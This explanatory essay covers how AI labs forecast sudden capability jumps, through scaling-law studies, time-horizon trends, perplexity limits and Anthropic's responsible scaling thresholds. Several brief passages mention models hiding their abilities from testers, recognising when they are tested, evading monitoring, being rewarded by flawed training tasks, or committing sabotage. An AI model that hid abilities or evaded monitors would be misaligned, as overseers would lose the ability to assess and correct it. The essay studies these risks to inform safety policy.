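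For most of a training run, a model gave the correct number a very low probability. The probability then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run. A lab that tested the checkpoint before the jump would have seen almost no sign of the ability.

The cause was a change in the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. To continue a repeated sequence, a model must find where the current number appeared before and copy the number that followed. Researchers call the parts of a model that do this "induction heads". Olsson and colleagues had reported in 2022 that the ability to learn from examples in a prompt appears within a short period of training, and linked it to these heads.

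Baherwani and colleagues then copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the successful checkpoint into the one before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model already had much of what the ability required. But the patterns formed at about the same time as the ability, so monitoring them might help a lab understand a jump without giving it much warning.

In delayed generalisation, also called "grokking", a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to solve new ones. Du and colleagues cite experiments by Power and colleagues in which this happened. The comparison with large language models is imperfect because they usually haven't fitted all their training text by the end of pretraining. But they may fit some patterns in it, such as addition, much earlier than the rest.

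These experiments show that an abrupt change is possible, but continuing a number sequence is a very simple skill. A cyberattack combines many skills, and a model may learn them at different times. Its success rate on the attack could therefore rise gradually, or stay near zero until the model learns the last essential skill.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

A lab would most like a forecast while all its models still fail. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to make one. Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on examples of a task, brings out an ability at a higher pretraining loss than prompting alone, and more examples bring it out earlier. They described a model's score with this formula:

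score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, and A is the speed of improvement once the ability appears. E is the loss at which it appears. They then fitted a second curve for the way E changes with D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C come from experiments with models that still fail when prompted. Extending the curve down to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a larger model should succeed without fine-tuning.

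Researchers made forecasts using versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, then checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. The method worked on all four tasks they tried, but how far ahead it could forecast varied from 1.9 to 4.3 times the training computation. Bengio and colleagues report that the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold per year. At that rate, the forecasts would give 5 to 11 months of warning, which might not be enough for a safeguard that takes a year to build. The method is also better at predicting where improvement starts than how far it will go.

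Forecasting can be easier once a model has begun to succeed at a task. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at Apple. They found that −log Q = A/C^α fitted the results well, where Q is the score, C is the training computation, and A and α differ for each test. The formula predicted scores on twelve tests for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as the models used to fit it, with an average error of 2 percentage points. But they fitted it only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, so it can't help a lab whose models all fail.

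Even these curves may not appear on every test. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39 percent. On a test of common sense, one research group's models got better and then worse as their loss fell, while another group's improved steadily. The groups used different designs and different numbers of answer choices. The other 61 percent of tasks include some on which scores were noisy, had no trend or got worse, so that figure is not an estimate of how often jumps happen.

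*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) reports the best result so far on forecasting a capability from models that still fail at it. The researchers made hard tests easier by giving models hints. They showed a model the first part of a worked solution, showed it the solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model that had seen the solution influence each word of the answer. With these hints, small models that otherwise scored near zero succeeded some of the time, and their scores rose smoothly as the hints got stronger. The researchers fit one formula to model size and hint strength together, and used it to predict how a larger model would do without hints.

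They tried the third method on Delphi, a series of models trained in the same way with increasing amounts of computation. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ calculations, they predicted the score of a model trained with 1,000 times as many. The large model solved 25.9 percent of the grade-school mathematics problems it was tested on, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points of that score. The forecast from an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low.

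| Method | Scores of the models used for the forecast | How far ahead it worked | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues: fine-tuning | Near chance | 1.9 to 4.3 times the computation | Training examples of the task |
| Krajewski and colleagues: direct curve | At least 5 points above chance | Up to 6.7 times | Models that already succeed sometimes |
| van Adrichem and colleagues: hints from a stronger model | Near chance | 1,000 times, in one series of models | Worked solutions and a stronger model |

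Across several families of models and three tests of mathematics and expert knowledge, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In one case, the ordinary method predicted a score near 100 percent for a model that scored 12 percent, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points. But half of the forecasts with hints still missed by more than 4.3 points, and the worst misses matter most to someone preparing for a jump. Random variation also affected the results. On Delphi, the average error was 3.3 points when the researchers averaged several training runs at most model sizes, but 10.2 points when they used one run at each size.

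van Adrichem and colleagues did not try the method on dangerous abilities. They suggest that a hint in a longer task could replay part of a successful attempt and let the model finish it. For the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, testers could start a weak model at step 25 and see whether it completes the rest, then move the starting point back. Biology would be harder, because nobody should carry out a complete attack to provide the worked solution.

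### Abilities gained in reinforcement learning

Most of these forecasts concern pretraining, but developers now get many of their gains from later stages of training. One of these is reinforcement learning, which needs much less data prepared in advance because the model learns from its own attempts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to progress during this stage. A curve based on the early part of a run that used 100,000 hours of processor time closely predicted the rest.

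This result is good evidence that labs can forecast a training run already under way. But the researchers measured success on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on programming would also become better at hacking. Scores also levelled off at different heights under different training methods, so a lab that changes its method can't rely on the curve from its old one.

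A lab can also expand reinforcement learning quickly. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 100,000 processor-hours for reinforcement learning on its R1-Zero model, only 3.75 percent of the computation used for pretraining. Ten times as much would still have been less than half the pretraining total, so a large increase in reinforcement learning may barely change a model's overall training computation.

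Later work gives narrower support for such forecasts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that simple formulas closely match progress over a limited range of computation. Its theoretical explanation assumes that training mainly makes a model choose valid strategies more often, so it does not cover a model that discovers a new strategy. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) looked at reinforcement learning more generally and argued that no scaling law holds for every environment, because the experience a system learns from changes as its behaviour changes.

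### Gains without a new training run

A model's capabilities can jump after a lab has tested it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an early example involving OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. In one test, the model exploited 5 percent of a set of software flaws called buffer overflows. Other researchers then gave it scaffolding, which is software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. With scaffolding, it exploited 71 percent on its first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

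These figures are old, and newer models may need less scaffolding because developers train them to use tools. But the figures show how large an elicitation gap can be. If the imaginary lab had set its capability threshold at 50 percent, the model would have scored far below the threshold on the first test, and better software would have taken it past the threshold with no change to its weights.

Post-training can have a similar effect. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training makes models with similar amounts of training computation vary widely in capability, so a forecast based only on computation can miss a large improvement.

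Tests on small models can also mislead a lab about which elicitation methods work on larger ones. Wei and colleagues reported that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers to mathematics problems only once training had used about 10²³ calculations. One form of training to follow instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse, but helped one with 68 billion. A lab that tested these methods only on small models would have underestimated how much they could help a larger one.

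Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper one, because a failure may only mean that the testers didn't draw the ability out. They accept that tests could in principle offer reassurance about misuse by people, if the testers were better than any likely attacker at drawing out dangerous abilities. For example, testers can use versions of the model without safety training, which outsiders normally can't get, but that advantage disappears if someone steals the weights. A model acting on its own might also use abilities that its testers never found.

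A safety margin often relies on an easier skill appearing before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model may gain both at once if the skills depend on the same missing ability. Better elicitation could also bring out both together, and more frequent testing wouldn't solve that problem.

### From small experiments to the next frontier model

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers still disagreed about how unpredictable these leaps are, and couldn't yet tell whether new methods would make them easier to forecast. The work on hints partly answers that question by showing that some abilities that look absent in small models are predictable if researchers know which test to use and have worked solutions for it. This weakens the claim that jumps are unpredictable in principle, but such predictions may not hold for a lab's next model, which may differ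 from its small ones in more than size.

Small experiments are most reliable when researchers keep everything except scale the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found scaling laws for loss in models with as few as 4 million parameters, but only after careful tuning. The law was accurate when they tried 256 combinations of settings for each model size, but they couldn't see it at all with 4 or 16. So a missing trend may result from badly tuned small models. They also found that small errors grow when researchers extend a curve to larger models, and their method assumes that the training data stays the same.

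Frontier developers change the data, architecture and post-training between models, often because they hope to improve faster than the old trend. Experiments with existing training methods can't measure the effect of a new method nobody has tried. If it works, it could improve performance on many tasks at once, including dangerous ones.

Forecasts also cannot cover an ability that nobody thought to test. The most successful experiments used well-known exams and mathematics problems, for which researchers could compare the prediction with a known result. Bengio and colleagues add that a model that gets 90 percent on a programming test may still be unable to build a working application, so researchers could predict a score accurately and still misjudge the harm a model could do.

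The imaginary lab could still use these methods to narrow the disagreement among its staff. It could add hints to its hacking tests for existing models, fine-tune those models on harmless parts of the task, and repeat the small training runs with different random seeds. If every forecast put the next model far below the danger line, the staff who say 20 percent would have a reason to lower their estimate for hacking. They would have less reason to lower it for biology, where the lab has no complete test, or for a model it plans to train in a new way.

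## Trend measurements and forecasts of a sudden jump

The imaginary lab can learn something about particular skills from small experiments. Forecasters usually estimate the chance of a jump in general ability by starting from the trend across released models and asking how far above it the next model could be.

### A forecast from task length

The 2025 forecast *How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?* relies on METR's "time horizon", the length of software task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The usual version is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. At the time of the forecast, the best models had a horizon of about two hours.

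The forecast covers only catastrophes that AI systems cause on their own and that kill at least 100 million people. The forecaster thought that causing one would probably take decades of skilled human labour, and chose one working year, or 2,000 hours, as a cautious lower limit. A model would therefore need a horizon 1,000 times as long as models had at the time, which is about ten doublings. The horizon was doubling every six months, so ten doublings would take five years. For all ten to happen within six months, the horizon would have to double about every 18 days.

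The forecaster then looked for past breakthroughs worth five years of progress. One candidate was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that it let developers get the same results with 10 to 50 times less computing. The forecaster converted this into 9 to 15 months of progress, assuming that better methods triple efficiency each year and account for a third of all progress. If the threefold yearly gain already includes every source of progress, the transformer was worth two to three and a half years, and two or three such breakthroughs would add up to five years. The forecaster also suspected that 9 to 15 months was too low. But the gain took time to arrive, as OpenAI's GPT-2 came two years after the paper that introduced transformers.

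AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a more worrying precedent. It may have brought five or more years of progress in a short time, though only in one field. A similar breakthrough in programming could let AI take over AI research, which might then produce several advances as large as the transformer in quick succession. The forecaster guessed that there was a less than 3 percent chance of AI research being automated within six months, and that even if it were, the results might take longer to arrive. The forecaster put the chance of a 2,000-hour horizon within six months below 2 percent, or at about 3 percent after allowing for unknown factors.

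That figure falls between the 1 percent and 20 percent given by the imaginary lab's two camps. But the lab can't put it directly into the break-even rule, because the forecast leaves out misuse by people, such as a novice making a biological weapon. Such misuse needs a much less capable model.

The forecaster also expected some warning, since a company would probably notice a tenfold increase before a thousandfold one. The company might miss the smaller increase if it tested too rarely during training, or if the model had learned to hide its ability.

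### Lowering the danger level

One commenter objected that AI models can already do some jobs that would take a person more than a year, such as writing a billion words of fiction. A job like that splits easily into short pieces. The longest part that can't be split is what matters, and the commenter doubted that a catastrophe has to include one that takes a year. For example, coordinated cyberattacks on infrastructure around the world might kill 100 million people without a part that long.

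The commenter thought that the first models with reliable one-month horizons might be no more limited by the length of a task than people are, and saw a small chance that one-week horizons would be enough. The commenter put the chance of a large AI catastrophe within six months below 5 percent, but didn't think time horizons were a good argument for that low estimate.

The starting point has changed as well. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis from spring 2026, reports that the horizon had been doubling about every three months since 2024 and Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February. The table shows how long the trend would take to reach each danger level under the old and newer figures.

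| Danger level | From 2 hours, doubling every 6 months | From 12 hours, doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | 26 months | 5 months |
| One working month (167 hours) | 38 months | 11 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 60 months | 22 months |

With the newer figures, progress at four times the trend rate would be more than enough to reach 2,000 hours in six months, whereas the original forecast required ten times the trend rate. If the trend simply continued, the horizon would reach one week within six months. However, these horizons are measured at 50 percent success, and the commenter was talking about reliable ones, which are shorter.

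No thousandfold jump had happened by April 2026. This is weak evidence for the 3 percent estimate, because six months without a jump would have been more likely than not even if the true chance had been 20 percent.

### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

A smaller jump did happen with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model compares it with the trend of the company's earlier models, using Anthropic's own version of an index from Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks into one score through item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together. This allows models tested on different benchmarks to be compared on one scale. Anthropic's version uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

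Anthropic fitted one straight line to the scores of its earlier frontier models and a second line to the most recent ones, then divided the second slope by the first. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which model started the second line. Progress speeds up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the second line starts at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it starts at Opus 4.6.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes its title from the larger ratio, since two months at 4.28 times the old pace equals 8.6 months at the old pace. But the paper's scores, read from Anthropic's graph, are roughly 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, and that 8-point gain would have taken only about six months at the old pace.

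Few benchmarks are hard enough to measure a model at this level precisely, so its score has a wide margin of error. The trend line is also based on only a handful of models. When Anthropic varied the data and the method, the bend in the line remained, but its size changed considerably. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the faster pace would continue.

The outside analysis extrapolated from the gain to a time horizon of about 87 hours for Mythos Preview, assuming that the horizon grows in step with the index. Reaching 2,000 hours from there would take four or five more doublings, or about 14 months at the usual pace. If the faster pace continued, the horizon would double every month and reach 2,000 hours in less than five months. The author thought Mythos Preview was more likely an outlier, and noted that Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the old trend.

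### Why the trend bent

The next forecast depends on what caused the bend. If AI had started to speed up AI research, each new model could make another jump more likely. Anthropic rejected this explanation after interviewing the researchers involved, who said they had made the key advances without much help from AI. Anthropic called their accounts its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive.

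The measurement also covers only past progress. Mythos Preview couldn't have helped cause a bend in the trend that happened before it existed, and its effect on later models was still unknown. Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

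The researcher Ryan Greenblatt calculated that a fourfold gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. This is also below double, but close enough that it's hard to see why doubling would need a gain ten times as large. The fourfold figure is shaky because it comes from an informal, voluntary staff poll.

Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had scaled up or improved pretraining, and guessed that it had used about 10²⁷ calculations. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, that is roughly in line with the long-term trend in computing, although it may have been above trend for Anthropic. Leaked information also suggested that the model belonged to a new tier, larger than Opus. The jump may also look bigger than it was if Anthropic had tuned its models to do well on its internal benchmarks.

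A lab knows how much computing it plans to use, so it could foresee a jump from scale, but not one from a research insight that nobody has had yet. It also can't learn much from the frequency of past jumps. If a company had released ten frontier models and one had shown a jump in capability, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.3 to 45 percent, and both camps at the imaginary lab could cite that range as support.

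### Sudden danger without a bend

A model can also become dangerous quite suddenly while staying exactly on trend. In a common form of item response theory, the chance that a model completes a task is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how steeply success rises with ability. Suppose a gain of 10 points raises success on some dangerous task from 10 to 90 percent. At the old pace of about 15.6 points a year, that takes less than eight months. If a lab released a model every eight months, one model could nearly always fail at the task and the next nearly always succeed, while a graph of general ability still showed a straight line. An 8-point gap between two models, like the estimated gap before Mythos Preview, could raise success from 15 to 85 percent.

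A large attack may need several abilities at once, such as hacking, persuasion and avoiding detection. If they all depend on general ability, they may appear at about the same time. If one lags, the others will have improved by the time it appears. The lag gives researchers time to study the other abilities separately, but only if they know which ones to look for.

The next model is therefore more likely to be unexpectedly dangerous than to break the trend. The imaginary lab's staff may disagree by a factor of twenty partly because some are estimating the first probability and others the second.

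### OpenAI's loss curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, or equivalently by pretraining loss, which he suggested underlies all these abilities. Pachocki also argued that developers mostly harness the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict a very large body of data. The essay includes measurements that OpenAI had previously kept secret.

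According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked perplexity since at least 2019. Since GPT-3.5, it has tested models on internal code it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose from about 37 percent to 47 percent.

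Pretraining loss in OpenAI's published models has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to the data and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until that month and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take two years and nine months at the old rate, and less than five months at the new one.

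Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the curve as evidence that developers can still gain a lot from pretraining. But the curve also shows that OpenAI gained little from pretraining for several years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from training after pretraining. A lab that tracked only this curve would have missed nearly all of that progress.

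The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this, but noted that OpenAI admits its test data is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, and it may not have corrected for the change.

The curve also does not show which abilities will appear at which loss. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted this for the abilities on OpenAI's graph. Du and colleagues likewise could identify their loss threshold only afterwards.

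### A limit on an unknown danger

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but admits not knowing what they will be and adds that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki also expects that, by then, the main methods for checking a model's alignment will work less well and models will more often recognise when someone is testing or training them.

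The essay therefore proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models check an AI's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Developers would then agree on the next limit.

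A limit on how low a model's loss may go could protect against abilities that nobody has thought of, because it doesn't require someone to name a dangerous ability in advance and build a test for it, as a capability threshold does. Developers can also forecast loss and measure it throughout a training run, so they can stop before reaching the limit. They would have to leave a safety margin, because loss can drop quickly near the end of a run as they lower the learning rate.

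### Comparing labs

A shared limit on loss has to be measured the same way for every model. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same code equally well, with a total loss of 100. The model that divides the code into 100 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token, while the one that divides it into 140 has a loss of 0.71 and appears to be on the edge of Pachocki's range. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were easy and that the essay was not a detailed proposal.

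In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the essay and published the company's loss curve. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, explains that readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not the loss values. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider this a minor problem because a third party could fairly easily make a single test set for all the companies.

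### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan's main objection, which is harder to address, is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards in reinforcement learning. The table combines the loss figures with each model's score on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
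| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 140 |

The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is 22 points, almost three times the estimated gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable.

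Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models with open weights, ability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as ability at the open-weight frontier (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). The limit could therefore at most halve the speed of progress. A dangerous ability that is a year away at full speed would arrive in about 23 months under the limit. Ivanov warns that the result might not apply to the leading closed labs, particularly if a limit forced them to concentrate on later training.

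Kaplan expects that change of focus and thinks it could make AI more dangerous. In reinforcement learning, a faulty task can reward a model for behaviour that nobody wanted. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, says Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The Rupture Brief adds that Kaplan proposes having outside evaluators work inside the labs, whereas OpenAI's essays mention no outside checks.

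### Cheating and stored-up progress

A developer could also raise a model's loss without making the model much less useful. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur, but the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch this trick at once, but they might find it much harder to judge a company that had switched to a new training objective for which ordinary loss was a poor measure.

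The most awkward objection for a lab worried about jumps is that a limit could cause one. Researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force, and companies would have a reason to save them up. If the developers later raised the limit, or one of them broke it, a company could use all the new methods at once. A thief could do the same with stolen methods. Zach Stein-Perlman raised this problem in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, and preferred to limit computing power or require a delay before companies use new models.

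Larsen and colleagues still support the limit, as long as a reasonable third party enforces it. They think delay is useful in itself, and that companies could amend a weak standard later. They would also restrict research on better pretraining methods, which would reduce stored-up progress. But they suspect that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build even smarter systems without crossing the limit.

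### A cap that moves

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more general limit. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman as calling for "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". These limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows and as people become more capable. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), companies would need safeguards in place before each step up.

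A moving cap is easier to accept than a permanent one because nobody has to give up more capable AI for good, but it is harder to apply. Loss on a company's internal code doesn't measure how far a model exceeds people, and "confidence in safety measures" is a judgement about probability. Two companies with different views of their safeguards would want to raise the cap at different times. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon know how to get strong evidence that it is safe to go on, and without such evidence the companies would have to base their decisions on the same kind of disputed estimates as before.

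### What the lab would still have to estimate

Suppose the imaginary lab agrees to a limit of 0.70 and forecasts that its next model will reach 0.69. It has to stop training early or train a smaller model, whether or not the two camps agree on the chance of a jump. People with very different estimates of that chance can accept such a rule in advance, just as they can accept an if-then commitment.

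The developers would still need some estimate to choose the limit. Pachocki's range is extrapolated from recent progress and isn't based on a known danger, so someone who thinks a jump is likely at 0.74 has reason to ask for a stricter limit. Tightening the limit delays useful models each time, and the developers can't judge whether the delay is justified without some estimate of the harm the stricter limit would prevent.

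If the forecast is 0.74, the limit allows the lab to train the model but doesn't determine whether it should first spend $50 million on protecting the weights. The staff still have to choose between 1 percent and 20 percent. They can't make that choice from the loss forecast alone, because the model could gain as much in later training as o3 did over GPT-4o.

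## Capability thresholds and safety margins in lab policies

A shared limit on loss is still only a proposal, but many AI companies already have their own policies, which consist mostly of if-then commitments. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that had adopted similar policies by early 2026. The policies differ in what triggers action and in whether a forecast is enough or a test result is required.

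### Anthropic's sixfold margin

Anthropic (2023) modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. The company placed its models at the time at AI Safety Level 2, which covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The policy defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or succeed at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's abilities outgrew the security measures already in place.

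Stopping training just short of a dangerous level of capability is hard, because models grow in large steps and good tests take time. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to trigger below the level it was worried about. It aimed for a sixfold safety margin in effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in methods. The company would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

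Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold margin, the tests trigger at 100 units. In the worst case, the lab tests at 99 units, finds nothing, and tests again at 396. The second test triggers, and the lab can still increase effective compute by about half before the model becomes dangerous. Anthropic made the margin larger than the interval between tests so that training could continue while the testers worked.

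The scheme fails if the warning sign appears too close to the danger. If the tests only trigger at 300 units, a lab that tests at 299 and then at 1,196 will discover the warning sign and the dangerous ability together. Let g be the effective compute at which the danger appears, divided by the effective compute at which the tests start to trigger. If the timing of the tests is random relative to the warning sign, the chance that no test falls in the gap is:

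P(no warning) = 1 − ln(g) / ln(4)

This holds for g between 1 and 4, and the chance is zero when g is above 4. For tests at every doubling, 2 replaces 4.

| Effective compute at which danger appears | Chance of no warning, testing every 4x | Chance of no warning, testing every 2x |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times the warning level | 0% | 0% |
| 3 times | 21% | 0% |
| 2 times | 50% | 0% |
| 1.5 times | 71% | 42% |
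| The same as the warning level | 100% | 100% |

Anthropic suggested that higher safety levels might need tests at every doubling. Testing that often would help if the warning sign came only slightly before the danger. But Barnett and Thiergart warned that the two might arrive together, and then no testing schedule would help.

So the margin works only if abilities improve gradually enough with effective compute that the warning sign appears well before the danger. In the published history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and had relied on observation and rough predictions. The company thought this posed little risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. That reasoning is weakest if abilities jump suddenly, which is when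 a lab would most need the margin.

Effective compute can also fail to reflect progress. The 2023 policy gives loss on a test set as an example of how to track effective compute. A lab that relied on pretraining loss would have detected the large gain in ability between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 only through the three-monthly tests.

### Time to stop, but not to build

A sixfold margin in computing can leave a lab little time. If a training run lasts 100 days at a steady pace and produces a dangerous model on the last day, the tests would trigger if run on day 17 or later, but on the unluckiest schedule the lab would not run them until day 67. That would leave 33 days, too few to build a safeguard that takes six months. The lab would have time to stop training, but it would then have to wait until the safeguard was ready before resuming.

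Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it described what would happen if a model triggered a capability test. Training could continue if the required security was ready. Otherwise, the company would pause and investigate whether the test had been too cautious. If a model had already passed the next capability level during training, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior executives would decide whether the danger was great enough to justify deleting them.

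Probability had only a small role in the 2023 policy. Before each training run, Anthropic would forecast the model's abilities, including how likely it was to reach the next level. These forecasts were "not hard commitments" and served to inform executives and the board. If the imaginary lab followed this policy, its board would hear about the 1 percent and 20 percent estimates, but the tests and safeguards would be the same for both.

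### From a fixed margin to a burden of proof

Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024, saying that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large the margin should be. It also lengthened the interval between regular tests from three months to six, because frequent testing had taken time that teams could have used to improve the tests.

Anthropic replaced the fixed margin with a full assessment in which it had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold. If it couldn't show this, it would act as though the model had already reached the threshold. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the assessment if the model's effective compute had grown at least fourfold on relevant tests, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation had accumulated.

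To make its case, the company had to identify the most likely and serious threats and test the model for the skills those threats required. It had to elicit the model's abilities using versions without safety training and the resources a realistic attacker might have. It also had to forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next full round of tests.

This reverses the burden of proof, much as the Wingspread Statement does. Under the 2023 policy, a test had to find something before Anthropic acted, whereas unresolved doubt was enough under version 2.2. Anthropic expected that it might need stronger safeguards long before a model was demonstrably close to a threshold. The change gives much better protection against a poor test, because an inconclusive result no longer counts as a pass.

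Anthropic did not say what probability counted as "unlikely". Staff would probably use the word for a 1 percent chance of crossing a threshold, but might or might not use it for a 20 percent chance. The company also had to show only that a crossing was unlikely "absent surprising advances" in techniques that outsiders could use to improve the model after training. It allowed some headroom for such improvements, but did not have to rule out a leap like the one scaffolding gave GPT-4 Turbo on software flaws.

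Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy still had rules for limiting or pausing training. If a model was just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could limit the next training increase to less than fourfold. If a model needed stronger security that wasn't ready, Anthropic would not train another model of equal or greater ability until that security was ready.

### Arguments in place of levels

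Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. In version 3.4, which took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes four thresholds:

- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
- A model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of this kind, with effects comparable to Covid-19 or worse.
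- People rely on a model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely.
- A model can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed the controls that each future safety level would require. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid. It recommends that a developer whose model reaches one of the policy's capability thresholds make a "strong argument" that the model will not cause the harm in question, and it leaves the method to the developer. It admits that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument. Ideally, it wants third parties to judge the arguments.

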